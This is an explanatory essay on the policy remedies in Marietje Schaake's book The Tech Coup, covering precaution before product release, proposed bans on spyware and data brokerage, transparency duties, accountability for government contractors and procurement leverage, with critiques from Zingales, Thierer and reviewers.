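# The policy remedies in Marietje Schaake's The Tech Coup

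## The book's argument and its list of remedies

Marietje Schaake, a Dutch writer on technology policy, sat in the European Parliament for the liberal party D66 from 2009 to 2019. She then moved to Stanford University, where she works at the Cyber Policy Center and the Institute for Human-Centered AI. Princeton University Press published her book *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley* in September 2024. In the first seven chapters she describes how technology companies came to make decisions that belong to democratic governments, and how governments have responded. Chapter 8, "Prioritizing the Public", is her list of what governments should do next.

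Schaake's interest in the subject goes back to her first months in parliament. In the summer of 2009, Iranians were protesting a disputed presidential election and sharing phone footage of the crackdown. Activists who had fled to Turkey told her that the authorities were using technology to track and censor them, and journalists found that Western companies had sold and serviced much of the equipment. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile of her, *Policy Impact Spotlight*, she concluded that the market alone would not make technology serve human rights and that rules were needed.

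### How governments lost the power to decide

"Tech coup" is Schaake's name for the shift of decision-making power from accountable democratic institutions to technology companies. In *Resisting the Tech Coup* (2024), an interview with Justin Hendrix of the news site Tech Policy Press, she included the well-known platforms as well as firms that sell spyware, build data centers or make chips. Some of them are small. NSO Group, whose Pegasus software breaks into phones, is far smaller than Google, but it sells capabilities that only intelligence services used to have.

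The process she describes reinforces itself. From the mid-1990s, American administrations of both parties largely left the industry to regulate itself, and for a long time European governments did much the same. Meanwhile, public bodies stopped building their own systems and instead bought cloud storage, databases and software to detect benefit fraud. As they bought more, they kept fewer people who understood the systems, and the suppliers treated the inner workings as trade secrets. Officials who know little about the technology are easier to sell to, so they respond to the next problem by buying more. Companies end up making decisions that affect the public, and voters can't remove anyone from office for those decisions.

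Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is one of her examples. Ukraine came to rely on it after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk switched the service on for Ukraine and later threatened to cut it off. In Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), an interview about the book, Schaake described this as Musk deciding who in Ukraine should have a connection. Previously, only states made such decisions, and they had to answer for them.

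Schaake blames governments at least as much as companies. In a newsletter interview, Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, she said that companies have only taken the space governments gave them. Some governments also want the products, especially spyware, for themselves. Her plainest example of neglect is the Dutch tax authority, which needed a new IT system and was told it would take an estimated six years. Until then, parliament can vote for tax changes that the authority cannot carry out. Schaake attributes this to blind trust in technology and the state's failure to keep its own experts, rather than to a supplier.

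In *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (2024), a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode, the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales asked Schaake why elected governments should be the ones to decide, given their carelessness. He argued that a government, unlike a company, can put people in prison, so giving it control over the companies and their data might make matters worse. Elected American presidents had restricted stem-cell research, he said, and he doubted that society was better off for it. Schaake conceded that nothing guarantees good rules, but answered that citizens know how to reverse a bad rule from an accountable institution and have no such means against a company's decision. She added that regulation can also bind the state, as data-protection law does. Her answer is modest, and each remedy in chapter 8 can fairly be judged by whether it makes a decision easier to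 trace to somebody and easier to undo.

### The six groups of remedies

The most detailed published summary of the chapter is Melanie Kolbe-Guyot's *Book Review*, written for the Center for Digital Trust at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. She sorts the proposals into six groups.

| Group | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Precaution | Keep products off the market while research on their possible harms is too thin |
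| Antidemocratic products | Ban commercial spyware, data brokerage (the collection and sale of personal data) and cryptocurrencies from unlicensed issuers; restrict facial recognition |
| Transparency | Label AI-generated media; disclose investors and bidders; hold companies that do a government's work to the government's own accountability laws |
| Government expertise and buying | Use purchasing contracts to set standards for software suppliers; create a technology expert service |
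| Accountability bodies | Put extra duties on companies that are too important to fail; set up independent arbitration of cyber incidents; cooperate among democracies |
| Public digital sphere | Measure how far public bodies depend on commercial technology; build a public stack; write technology-neutral laws; improve digital literacy |

These proposals require different amounts of political effort. A government can rewrite its own purchasing contracts without persuading anyone abroad. A ban on spyware requires a law and an authority to enforce it, and cooperation among democracies requires other countries to agree. When Futurepolis asked which measures mattered most, Schaake named purchasing and the accountability rule for government contractors, which are both among the easier proposals to carry out.

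Kolbe-Guyot finds the list realistic, mainly because Schaake took many of the items from rules that already exist in other sectors or regions. She also criticizes the chapter for fully discussing some problems for the first time among the solutions, and for moving back and forth between technologies that are antidemocratic by nature and companies that behave badly with ordinary products. The second criticism matters in practice because antidemocratic technologies call for a ban, while badly behaved companies call for supervision.

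### The smaller proposals

The "stack" is the set of layers that digital services run on, from undersea cables and data centers up to the applications people see. A public stack would be services and infrastructure that serve the public interest and that technology companies do not own; Futurepolis gives social media platforms as an example. The purpose is to give users such as cities and schools an alternative, so that they can refuse a supplier's terms. Someone has to build and run that alternative, however, and the Dutch tax authority is a discouraging example. Public control is not a sufficient safeguard either. In Kolbe-Guyot's summary of chapter 7, Schaake credits India with building digital public infrastructure but also describes a government there that uses technology against its opposition.

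Schaake wants democracies to make technology policy together, through a supranational body that Futurepolis likens to a World Trade Organization or G20 for technology. Some companies have market values larger than the economies of many countries, so a state that acts alone has little leverage. Zingales proposed Europe and India as the core, a kind of consumers' union with enough buyers to impose conditions on sellers. He acknowledged that India's democratic credentials are in question and that the United States might need to win over only two European governments to stop any joint action. Schaake thought the idea worth exploring, and replied that vetoes are more of a problem in foreign policy than in the EU's single market, where member states are "pretty much aligned" on technology. The American position has since become a bigger obstacle. In early 2025 she told Brianna Rosen, in *Q&A with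 Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*, that without American leadership on AI regulation, global efforts would weaken and undemocratic governments would shape them more easily.

Arbitration of cyber incidents addresses a narrower problem. Private security firms often hold the best evidence after a cyberattack, so they are frequently the first to name a culprit. With an independent court, a public body would do this instead, but it would still need the firms' evidence and states willing to accept its findings.

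Technology-neutral laws would set out principles, such as non-discrimination, and leave regulators to apply them to whatever products appear. Schaake argues that a law full of technical detail is out of date by the time it takes effect. She would require regular reviews of each law, such as every four years, and give enforcement bodies more discretion and more money. The money may matter more than the drafting, since the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already consists largely of general principles, and she still calls it a good law gone bad because authorities enforce it so poorly.

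Digital literacy, the last of the smaller items, would help people understand the services they use and what those services do with their data. The main objection comes from Schaake herself, who told Stanford HAI that consumer choices are not enough because the gap in power between a single user and a technology company is too wide. Literacy could still help indirectly if people who understand the companies' political role ask more of their representatives.

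### Break-ups, Section 230 and the question of feasibility

Schaake told Futurepolis that she did not call for breaking up the largest companies because competition law already allows it, and that she would be happy to see a break-up tomorrow if there were grounds for one. Her reservation is that antitrust is an economic tool that may protect democracy as a side effect, whereas she wants rules that address the harm to democracy directly. Antitrust would also do very little about a firm like NSO Group, whose danger lies in its product rather than its market share. In *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?*, a review written at Stanford, Oluwakemisola Adeusi lists antitrust break-ups among the book's solutions, but this does not fit what Schaake says in interviews.

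Her position is similar on Section 230, the clause of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Zingales would have put it at the center. He prefers liability to regulation because he thinks it protects minorities better than majority rule does, and he pointed to the enormous sum Fox News had to pay the voting-machine company Dominion over false claims. Schaake answered that the American debate on speech and liability is stuck, partly because of the First Amendment, and that discrimination and government purchasing deserve attention too. Someone also still has to write the rules for when a company is liable. She does think Congress should rewrite Section 230, with lighter duties for small or non-profit services such as Wikipedia.

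As Zingales paraphrased her on the Chicago Booth Review podcast, Schaake makes her proposals without discussing whether they could pass, because that discussion would endanger much of what she hopes for. This is reasonable, since a list limited to what the US Congress might adopt would be very short. But the Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer found little advice in the book on how to muster political will, and the Bob on Books reviewer regretted the lack of any discussion of how to mobilize the public.

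The gap is especially serious for this book. If governments lost their power because they were unwilling to use it, a list of things for them to do assumes the willingness they lacked. Schaake has partly addressed this elsewhere. She told the podcast's hosts that national security officials had begun to worry about their dependence on technology companies, which she had not expected when she came to Stanford, and that these officials might form new coalitions for regulation. She also said in GZERO Media's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?* that governments could take several common-sense steps right away because so little had been done so far.

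### Democracy or American capitalism

Kolbe-Guyot's main objection is to Schaake's account of what caused the tech coup. Schaake ends her comparison of the United States, the EU, China and India by contrasting authoritarian states, which digital technology has strengthened, with democracies that "misguidedly continue to trust that free markets will lead to free societies". Kolbe-Guyot argues that where the problem is companies capturing the state, the relevant contrast is instead between market capitalism and state-led economies, and that the tech coup is partly a product of unfettered American-style capitalism. She adds that Schaake says little about how the US government uses these companies to extend its influence.

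The two explanations overlap, since elected presidents and legislators chose to leave the American market so free. But the EU offers some evidence for Kolbe-Guyot's explanation, because its member democracies have written far stricter rules and still depend on American suppliers. If she is right, better-informed legislators and more open contracts will help less than Schaake hopes. Competition law and public investment, which get less space in chapter 8, would then deserve more.

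Two editions of the book are in circulation, with different page numbering. Kolbe-Guyot cites the sentence about free markets from page 208, which matches the 2024 edition, while GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?* cites it from page 221. That review has 2024 in its heading, but it also quotes a remark from page 7 about the "takeover and remaking of the US government that is happening", which Schaake must have written after the November 2024 election. Page 221 therefore belongs to the later edition, the September 2025 paperback, which has 344 pages compared with the original's 336. The main remedies appear to be the same in both, judging by Bob on Books' summary of the paperback.

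Schaake's diagnosis is darker in the later edition. On page 7 she writes that the word "coup" may no longer cover what is going on, and describes a "merger between American politics and narrow business interests". In 2024 she was mostly addressing governments that had been negligent, and a list of reforms can persuade a negligent government more easily than one that shares the companies' interests. Before the election, Schaake told Hendrix that people outside the United States underestimate what its courts and state legislatures can do.

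## Precaution before release and bans on harmful products

The first two groups of remedies would keep products off the market. Schaake proposes a pause on products that nobody has studied properly, so that researchers can examine them. She also proposes bans or strict limits on four kinds of product that she already regards as harmful to democracy.

### The precautionary principle in EU law

The precautionary principle lets authorities restrict a product whose possible harms are serious but not yet well understood. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases EU environmental policy on the principle without defining it. The working rules come from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which also covers human, animal and plant health. Authorities may invoke the principle only after someone has identified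 a possible harm and scientists have evaluated the data without being able to determine how large the risk is. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". Authorities may fund research, warn the public or order a product off the market, and the Commission accepts that doing nothing is sometimes right. Any measure must be proportionate, take account of the drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and stay open to review.

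Normally, consumers or public authorities have to show that a product is dangerous. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Authorities may also shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but not for all products. According to the European Parliament's study *The precautionary principle*, most experts agree that the principle itself requires neither a ban nor a reversed burden of proof.

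Schaake uses the example of genetically modified crops in McKinsey's *Making tech work for us*, an interview about the book. An engineered crop may resist disease, she explained, while nobody knows how it will affect biodiversity once it spreads. Companies in the EU must therefore show that such a crop is safe before receiving authorization, according to the Rathenau Institute's *Stakeholders of the precautionary principle*.

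The current law on these crops dates from 2001. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it also covers plants made with newer gene-editing methods. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for some of these plants in 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted them in June 2026. According to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), plants whose genetic changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding will get much the same treatment as ordinary crops. The rules apply from July 2028. Europe can revise a precautionary rule when the science changes, but this revision will have taken ten years from the court's ruling.

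### Schaake's release procedure

Schaake described the precautionary principle to Stanford HAI as a pause to assess an innovation's effects on society before it is widely used. She said EU authorities had not invoked the principle for AI, partly because of the push to use AI and partly because the EU had passed a separate AI law.

Schaake would make a pause before release a routine step. A company would have to tell the authorities, in confidence, about any product it plans to sell that lacks "a sufficient research base", a phrase the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes from the book. An independent board of experts would decide whether the precautionary principle applies, and academic researchers would get access to the product to assess it. According to Kolbe-Guyot's summary, the product would stay off the market until there was enough research on its possible harms and enough consensus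 about them.

Schaake's trigger for precaution is broader than the one in EU law. The Commission wants preliminary evidence of a danger, whereas Schaake would have companies report a lack of evidence. Very little new software has been independently studied when it goes on sale, so her rule could apply to a great many products.

To see how the steps would work, suppose that a company called Lumen has developed an earpiece that tells its wearer whether the other person in a conversation is lying. Lumen has tested it on 400 volunteers in a laboratory, but never in job interviews or police stops, so it files a confidential notice. The board considers false accusations a plausible harm, finds the research limited and decides that precaution applies. University researchers then discover that the earpiece wrongly flags people speaking a second language as liars twice as often as it does native speakers.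 Lumen changes the software, but a second round of tests is inconclusive.

Neither Kolbe-Guyot nor the Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer reports the rules that would determine what happens next. The inconclusive result keeps the earpiece off the market if Lumen has to prove it is safe, but allows it to go on sale if the board has to prove it is dangerous. Without a time limit, the researchers could ask for a third round of tests and then a fourth. Lumen also needs somewhere to appeal if it thinks the board has misread the evidence.

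EU practice suggests that the burden of proof would depend on the case and that courts could review a decision to pause a product's release. It also suggests that the pause would last as long as the science remained inconclusive and the risk seemed too high, with periodic reviews instead of a deadline. An open-ended pause would hurt a small company more than a large one, which can rely on income from its other products.

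The procedure also relies on companies to admit what they don't know. A confident or dishonest company would file nothing, so the law would need a penalty for failing to report. Schaake also told Hendrix that decisions to roll out powerful technologies should be "much more of a societal debate". But the confidentiality that protects Lumen's trade secrets also keeps people from knowing about the earpiece and debating it.

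Schaake softened her position after finishing the book. She told McKinsey that she was not suggesting the "precautionary principle 101" for AI and other emerging technologies, but that regulators could learn from it and look more closely at a product before it enters the market. This could mean anything from a questionnaire to a license. She has been firmer about timing. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Making emerging technologies safe for democracy* (2024), she and Steven Schuurman wrote that waiting until technologies reach the market "is waiting too long". The EU's Code of Practice for AI models, which she later helped to write, has a precaution clause.

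### Zingales on waiting, innovation and liability

On the Chicago Booth Review podcast, Luigi Zingales said nobody knows what genetically modified crops or new vaccines will do over 20 or 30 years, and asked whether Schaake wanted to wait that long before release. She replied that the question with vaccines is who decides when to release them, and that accepting a risk should be more of a public decision than a private one. She contrasted vaccines with Clearview AI, which scraped billions of faces from the internet and put a facial recognition product on the market before any public body had considered whether it should.

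That is a good argument for a public decision, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. Schaake could have answered Zingales better with the example of vaccines, which shows that public approval before release need not take decades. Regulators have to approve vaccines before sale, and they approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after the pandemic began, although nobody could yet know the long-term effects. The history of the EU's crop rules better supports Zingales's position.

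He also argued that Europe tends to use precaution while the United States relies on liability, and that Europe has innovated much less over the past 20 or 30 years. Schaake addressed this point in her interview with Futurepolis, saying that Europe's shortage of capital long predates its technology rules. She added that European companies face different national rules and languages, which make it harder for a Swede to do business in Portugal. She named access to capital again when she spoke to Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*.

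Her reply holds up for digital technology. If EU authorities have never invoked the precautionary principle for AI, as she says, the principle can't have held European AI companies back. It may well have held back crop science, where the EU did apply it. Schaake also accepts that precaution can have drawbacks. She told GZERO Media that regulation sometimes produces innovation, as sustainability goals did with electric cars, but that innovation "may have to suffer a little bit" for the common good.

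Schaake's reply on liability was that somebody still has to write the rules. That doesn't settle whether a check before release works better than a lawsuit afterwards. Zingales himself gave a stronger argument for the check. He said a large data company has a monopoly over its data, so nobody else can see the effects of what it does. Those effects would be hard to prove in court. Some costs also have no obvious plaintiff. Schaake told Hendrix that if AI displaces workers, society may have to pay for their retraining and benefits, and AI companies will not.

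Zingales raised the problem of capture only in the closing discussion with his co-host, Bethany McLean, so Schaake did not reply to it. He said that a few technocrats with the power to manage innovation would face enormous lobbying, and that companies can capture an agency more easily than they can capture angry parents. Schaake's own book supports his concern. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she writes that in 2019, 75 percent of newly hired lobbyists for Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google came from congressional offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. Board members who hope to become lobbyists later have a reason to be lenient.

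Schaake comes closest to addressing the problem of a captured board when she points out that citizens know how to reverse a bad public rule. That would help only if citizens could see what the board had decided and why, which confidential notices would make difficult.

### Thierer's case for releasing first

The policy analyst Adam Thierer develops the case against precaution more fully in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He argues that people make a technology safer by using it and correcting the faults they find, and that requiring its maker to prove it safe first stops this learning. The losses are hard to see because they are products that never appear. Precaution also misses harms, since regulators can only look for those somebody has thought of. Thierer would let companies release most AI products without permission and leave the problems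 to courts, product recalls and consumer-protection law. He makes exceptions for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example.

Thierer attacks a strict version of the principle that requires innovators to disprove every theoretical harm. The EU's version is milder, but his point about unforeseen harms still applies to Schaake's board. A board reviewing Facebook in 2004, when it was a directory for college students, would probably not have asked whether people in Myanmar might one day use it to call for genocide, as they did in 2017.

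But learning from mistakes works only if somebody can repair the damage. Once a company like Clearview has copied billions of faces and sold the means to search them, a fine does not restore anyone's anonymity. Thierer's exception for irreversible harm could cover such a case, so he and Schaake may disagree less about Clearview than about products like Lumen's earpiece, which a recall could take out of use. Stirling (2016), who defends precaution, attributes the intensity of the criticism more to the influence of powerful interests on regulation than to any flaw in the principle. That may explain the intensity, but it does not settle whether Thierer's argument about learning is right.

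### The four product curbs

Futurepolis summarizes Schaake's position on spyware, data brokers, facial recognition and cryptocurrency as "ban or severely restrict", but Kolbe-Guyot reports a different degree of severity for each.

Schaake would ban both exports and imports of commercial spyware, which she told Futurepolis is an illegitimate product. Yet according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer, she thinks Pegasus would be a valuable weapon against terrorists if an agency such as the CIA had developed it under existing privacy laws. She therefore objects mostly to private companies selling such power to anyone who can pay. A trade ban would not stop a government from buying spyware from a domestic company, although she finds it baffling that democracies can still use it with so few restrictions.

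Sheniak (2025), a security researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks simply allowing or banning spyware exports is too crude, because most governments regard spyware as legitimate and it will not disappear. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that new sellers might replace NSO Group and urged democracies to try to influence investors as well.

Existing laws restrict commercial spyware but do not ban its trade. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Schaake told Hendrix that this was "much more far-reaching" than anything the EU had done, but noted that the US government can easily give up commercial spyware because it develops its own hacking tools. A 2021 EU regulation requires companies to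 get a license to export listed surveillance tools, and the European Media Freedom Act has restricted the use of spyware against journalists since August 2025.

Schaake would outlaw data brokerage entirely. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast, she said that data about visits to abortion centers had already been used to prosecute women in the United States. A ban would end the sale of such records, but it would do much less about companies such as Google and Meta, which collect data from their own users and sell advertising. It might even strengthen them by removing other sources of data.

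The EU has not outlawed data brokering, but the GDPR requires brokers to have a legal ground, such as consent, to process personal data. In the United States, a 2024 federal law bans brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but does not restrict domestic sales. California's Delete Act goes further and, since August 2026, has required brokers to act on deletion requests that residents can send to all of them at once.

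On facial recognition, Kolbe-Guyot reports that Schaake proposes strict legal provisions and limits on the use of personal data. The Futurepolis interviewer attributed a stronger position to her, a more or less outright ban. The Clearview case shows why she wants legislation, because the company scraped faces from Facebook even though Facebook said this was against its rules.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. It also lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. In the United States the strictest rules come from states and cities. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face.

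Schaake's ban on cryptocurrencies would cover only those not issued by a licensed organization. According to her publisher, Princeton University Press, the reasons are that cryptocurrency has wiped out the savings of millions of people and threatens the stability of the financial system. Taken literally, the rule would ban Bitcoin, because a network of computers creates its new coins and there is no issuer to license.

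EU and American legislators have applied the licensing idea mainly to stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, fully applicable since December 2024, only authorized issuers may offer stablecoins to the public, but Bitcoin remains legal. The American GENIUS Act of July 2025 will allow only licensed companies to issue payment stablecoins, starting no later than January 2027.

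### Enforcement and mixed uses

The Futurepolis interviewer doubted that anyone could enforce such bans, since the technologies already exist and developers can work in secret or move to less democratic countries. Schaake answered that a ban creates a moral threshold because democracies use it to declare what they will not do. She said it "will never be waterproof", but states can punish violations, and she recalled that Belgian chemical companies had stood trial for exports to Syria. Her argument is convincing for spyware, because a company sells an expensive product to few customers and prosecutors can look for the contracts. Bitcoin has no company to put on trial, although a government could still forbid exchanges from trading it.

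The interviewer also pointed out that cryptocurrencies have helped activists under authoritarian governments collect donations, and asked who should decide that a technology is too harmful to exist. Schaake said any democratic government may legitimately make that decision. As with vaccines, she says who should decide but not how governments should weigh the activists' needs against the losses of people who put their savings into cryptocurrency.

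Kolbe-Guyot's complaint that the book blurs the distinction between harmful products and harmful conduct is relevant to all four curbs. Spyware breaks into someone's phone whenever it works as intended, so a ban on the product makes sense. The harm from a data broker's files depends on who buys them and why, and facial recognition can unlock a phone for its owner or identify a protester in a crowd. For these two, a law has to specify the conduct it forbids, as the AI Act does with scraping.

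## Transparency, companies that do the state's work, and public expertise

Schaake's proposals would leave most technology products legal. Her next remedies would give the public more information about the companies that make these products and set conditions for the companies that governments hire.

### Disclosure and the data center bids

Schaake wants publishers to label AI-generated media, and she wants technology companies to reveal who has invested in them. Companies that bid to build a data center would have to use their real names, and operators would publish how much energy and water their data centers use.

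The limits of the labeling duty are hard to set. Kolbe-Guyot describes it as a rule for media, whereas Futurepolis describes a duty to disclose any use of AI. AI now filters email, ranks search results and helps people write ordinary documents, so the broader duty would put notices on almost everything, and readers would soon ignore them. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure only in particular cases, such as deepfakes.

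Schaake would also outlaw covert investments, such as those made through shell companies. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast, Zingales picked out one investor she mentions in the book, a Saudi prince with a stake in Twitter (now X). He suspected the prince wanted influence, because the investment had done so badly. The stake was already public knowledge, but Zingales said he should have known about it, and his co-host had forgotten. Disclosure only helps if someone, such as a journalist or regulator, looks for the information.

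The case for disclosure is strongest for data centers. According to GCN Press' account of the book, Google won tax cuts under a pseudonym for a large data center in Texas in 2019, and local people learned who had received them only after the law had passed. Schaake told Stanford HAI that part-time city councillors in the Netherlands had to decide whether to allow a hyperscale data center, the largest kind, in their area. They faced billion-dollar companies with their own lawyers, accountants, consultants and PR firms.

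A councillor who knows that the bidder is Google can ask a town that already has a Google data center how many permanent jobs it brought. The councillor can't check that record if the bid names only a shell company registered last year. If the bidder also has to say how much electricity it will use, the councillor can ask the grid operator whether local businesses would have to wait longer for a connection. Schaake said that grids in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain were already close to their limits, with many more data centers on the way.

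The councillors would still be part-timers without engineers of their own. Companies also have an ordinary reason to use a pseudonym, since landowners raise their prices when they know Google is buying. The law could let a company buy land under a pseudonym but require it to disclose its real name before any public body votes on a permit or tax break. Schaake told Albergotti that she did not think it was too much to ask these companies "to at least tell us who they are".

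Schaake said in 2024 that companies had no obligation to report their energy and water use. That was too broad, because operators of all but the smallest data centers in the EU had to begin reporting both that year. But the 2024 rules provide for publishing totals by country, which would not help a councillor who wants to know about one site.

### Access for independent researchers

Schaake would give researchers access to company information that is of little use to the public in raw form. In Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, she said academics should have more data and computing power, because lobbyists usually frame the debate about technology. She does not assume that the research would support her, and told Albergotti that more transparency might show that people have overestimated the effect of disinformation on public health.

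Zingales suggested requiring companies to share data with public agencies so that researchers could run experiments on it. But he saw a conflict with privacy, since the agencies would then hold what Google and Facebook know about people. Schaake replied that companies are good at using privacy to their own advantage. She asked why privacy is a problem when academics see the data but not when the company holds it. She added that nobody takes a car company's word that its airbags are safe, and that independent researchers should likewise check an AI company's claim to have made its language model less discriminatory.

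The airbag comparison works well for AI models, because researchers can put thousands of test questions to a model without seeing anyone's personal data. It works less well for social media, where the evidence of how a service affects its users is in their own records. Zingales's concern is justified there, because every additional copy of the data can leak or be misused. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled Facebook users for political campaigns, got its data from an academic who had collected it with an app.

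Companies also misuse the argument. An article excerpted by The Living Library criticizes them for citing the GDPR, a law meant to protect citizens, to keep information about themselves secret. A sensible compromise is to let approved researchers analyze the data on a secure system and take away only their results. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

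### The public accountability extension

Schaake would apply disclosure duties to companies in general and the public accountability extension to technology companies that carry out tasks for a government. In a passage from the book quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she says that any law that keeps government bodies transparent and accountable should apply equally to these technology companies. The reviewer considers the extension her most promising idea, and Schaake told Futurepolis that it would have "a quite systemic impact".

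She gave Stanford HAI three examples of how governments now escape accountability by hiring companies:

- In many places the police may not hack into a suspect's phone, so they pay a company to do it and can still say that they don't hack.
- The US Constitution forbids state and local governments to discriminate between citizens on sensitive grounds, but the software they use often does so and nobody answers for it.
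- Journalists can request government records under freedom of information laws, but a contractor may have kept poor records or may refuse to release them because they are proprietary.

Suppose a city uses a company's software to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and a journalist asks how often the software flags innocent people. Today the city can say it doesn't have the figures, and the company can say the law doesn't apply to it. Under the extension, the company would have to keep such figures and release them as a city department would. If the software turned out to select mostly immigrants, the people selected could bring a claim against the company as well as the city.

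The records example fits the rule best because neither of the other two is obviously a law about transparency or accountability. A ban on police hacking limits what the police may do, and a ban on discrimination protects a right. Legislators who wanted to cover all three would have to say so in the text. They would also have to distinguish suppliers that carry out a government task, such as scoring welfare claims, from those that only sell a ministry products such as word processors. Cloud providers are harder to classify because they store public records without making decisions about them, but Schaake mentions companies that store government information, which suggests that she would include them.

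Part of the idea is already law in places such as Florida, where the public records law covers private businesses that act on behalf of a public agency. Extending such laws would raise costs for contractors, and small ones might stop bidding, which would leave governments more dependent on the largest suppliers. Limiting the disclosure duties to records about the public task would reduce that risk.

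### Trade secrets

The greater difficulty is that the government's transparency laws have exceptions. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so if it applied to the fraud-detection company, the company could answer the journalist's request and still not disclose how its software works.

Before she wrote the book, Schaake argued in a 2020 Brookings article, *Trade secrets shouldn’t shield tech companies’ algorithms from oversight*, that lawmakers should revisit trade secret protection where it hides a company's effect on the public interest. She wrote that American and European trade secret laws do not clarify the exemptions for algorithms that companies build and governments use. *Trade Secrecy’s Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes how firms can use the protection to stop journalists, watchdogs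 and criminal defendants from finding out whether the firms are doing something dangerous or biased.

The law could require companies to publish error rates and test results while showing source code only to a court or an auditor. This would protect most of what a company can fairly keep secret, because a competitor could exploit the fraud software's code, but the share of innocent people it accuses is of little commercial use to anyone. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns against relying too much on such expert oversight and favors giving affected communities direct control. Publishing the error rates would at least give those communities evidence for their arguments.

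### Companies that act without a government contract

The extension would cover only companies that work for a government, and some of the companies that worry Schaake most do not. She told Stanford HAI that security companies attack hackers across borders to protect their clients or networks, using "offense as defense". She described such operations to Hendrix as excessive because the companies have no mandate for them. A bank that hires one of these companies is a private client, so public accountability laws would not apply to the company's work.

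For these cases Schaake wants international law, regulation and enforcement to match those of the physical world, where a company could not send armed guards into another country to recover a client's property. Many countries already forbid breaking into other people's computers, whatever the motive. The United States, for example, makes no general exception for victims who hack back. More consistent prosecution would therefore achieve a good deal, but a government that benefits from a company's attacks has little reason to prosecute.

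Hitting back is also dangerous because attackers often work through somebody else's computers. A company that traces an attack to a hospital's server and disables the server has harmed another victim. Governments face the same uncertainty about who is behind an attack when they decide whether to retaliate against a country.

Schaake's arbitration court would address this uncertainty for attacks between countries. The affected state would bring the case, companies would hand over their evidence, and independent experts would say who was responsible and how sure they were. The court would need companies to be legally required to share evidence. PortSwigger's *Better incentives to build secure products needed, former MEP tells conference* reports that Schaake proposed something close to this in a 2021 conference talk, calling for stronger transparency requirements and better information sharing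 after incidents.

Arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it, and a state that has secretly attacked another has no reason to agree. A body that could investigate without the accused state's consent would be more useful, even if it could only publish its findings. Victims may hesitate too, because sharing evidence can reveal weaknesses in their defenses and what their intelligence services know.

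### Government contracts as leverage

Schaake told Project Syndicate that the standards in government contracts shape markets, and gave the American order against commercial spyware as an example. She would have contracts require transparency, privacy and accountability, and penalize negligence and discrimination. In the 2021 talk, she also wanted security to be a requirement for winning a government software contract.

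Small public bodies, such as schools and public libraries, cannot negotiate such terms themselves and usually accept what a software seller offers. Schaake told Futurepolis that governments should therefore write model contracts for them. Money would remain a problem. ITPro's *Black Hat Europe* notes that a hospital that needs another nurse will hire one before it replaces outdated software. A model contract could help by requiring the supplier to provide security updates for as long as the hospital uses the product, although the supplier would probably include the cost in its price.

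Her toughest proposal is a three-strikes rule, under which software and cybersecurity companies would lose access to government contracts after a few cases of negligence or discrimination. She told Albergotti that it could also apply to companies that don't do what they say they will.

The Futurepolis interviewer doubted that governments have the leverage for this. Microsoft received about $500 million from US federal contracts in fiscal year 2023, or 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, and it knows the government can hardly manage without many of its services. Schaake replied that governments "can still change the contracts", and that Microsoft's many security breaches would make it "very eligible for being struck out". She said governments can have leverage as long as they assert themselves.

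The 0.2 percent figure is the weaker part of the objection. It probably understates the government's spending on Microsoft software, because agencies buy much of it through resellers. It also leaves out states, cities, schools and every foreign government. If enough of them used the same model contract, even Microsoft would have to take the contract's terms seriously.

Schaake's reply does not address the dependence. *The Software Licensing Disease Infecting Our Nation's Cybersecurity*, an opinion piece in Dark Reading, puts Microsoft's share of the US government's collaboration and communications technology at 85 percent. An agency that dropped Microsoft would have to replace its email and document software at once, and Microsoft knows that no agency will do so. ProPublica found that, starting in 2021, the company shut competitors out of valuable federal contracts by bundling its products,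 and that it won more federal business even as it left the government vulnerable to hacks. Better contract terms might have prevented the bundling, but the government was buying more from Microsoft even after several breaches.

The three-strikes rule would work better against a small supplier that depends on government sales and is easy to replace. It might therefore punish small companies and spare the ones Schaake has in mind. It would also give every supplier a reason to hide its failures, even though she wants companies to share more information about incidents. Governments could reduce that problem by counting only negligent failures and treating a prompt report as a point in the company's favor. They could also begin with a lighter penalty, such as barring a company from new contracts for the product that failed.

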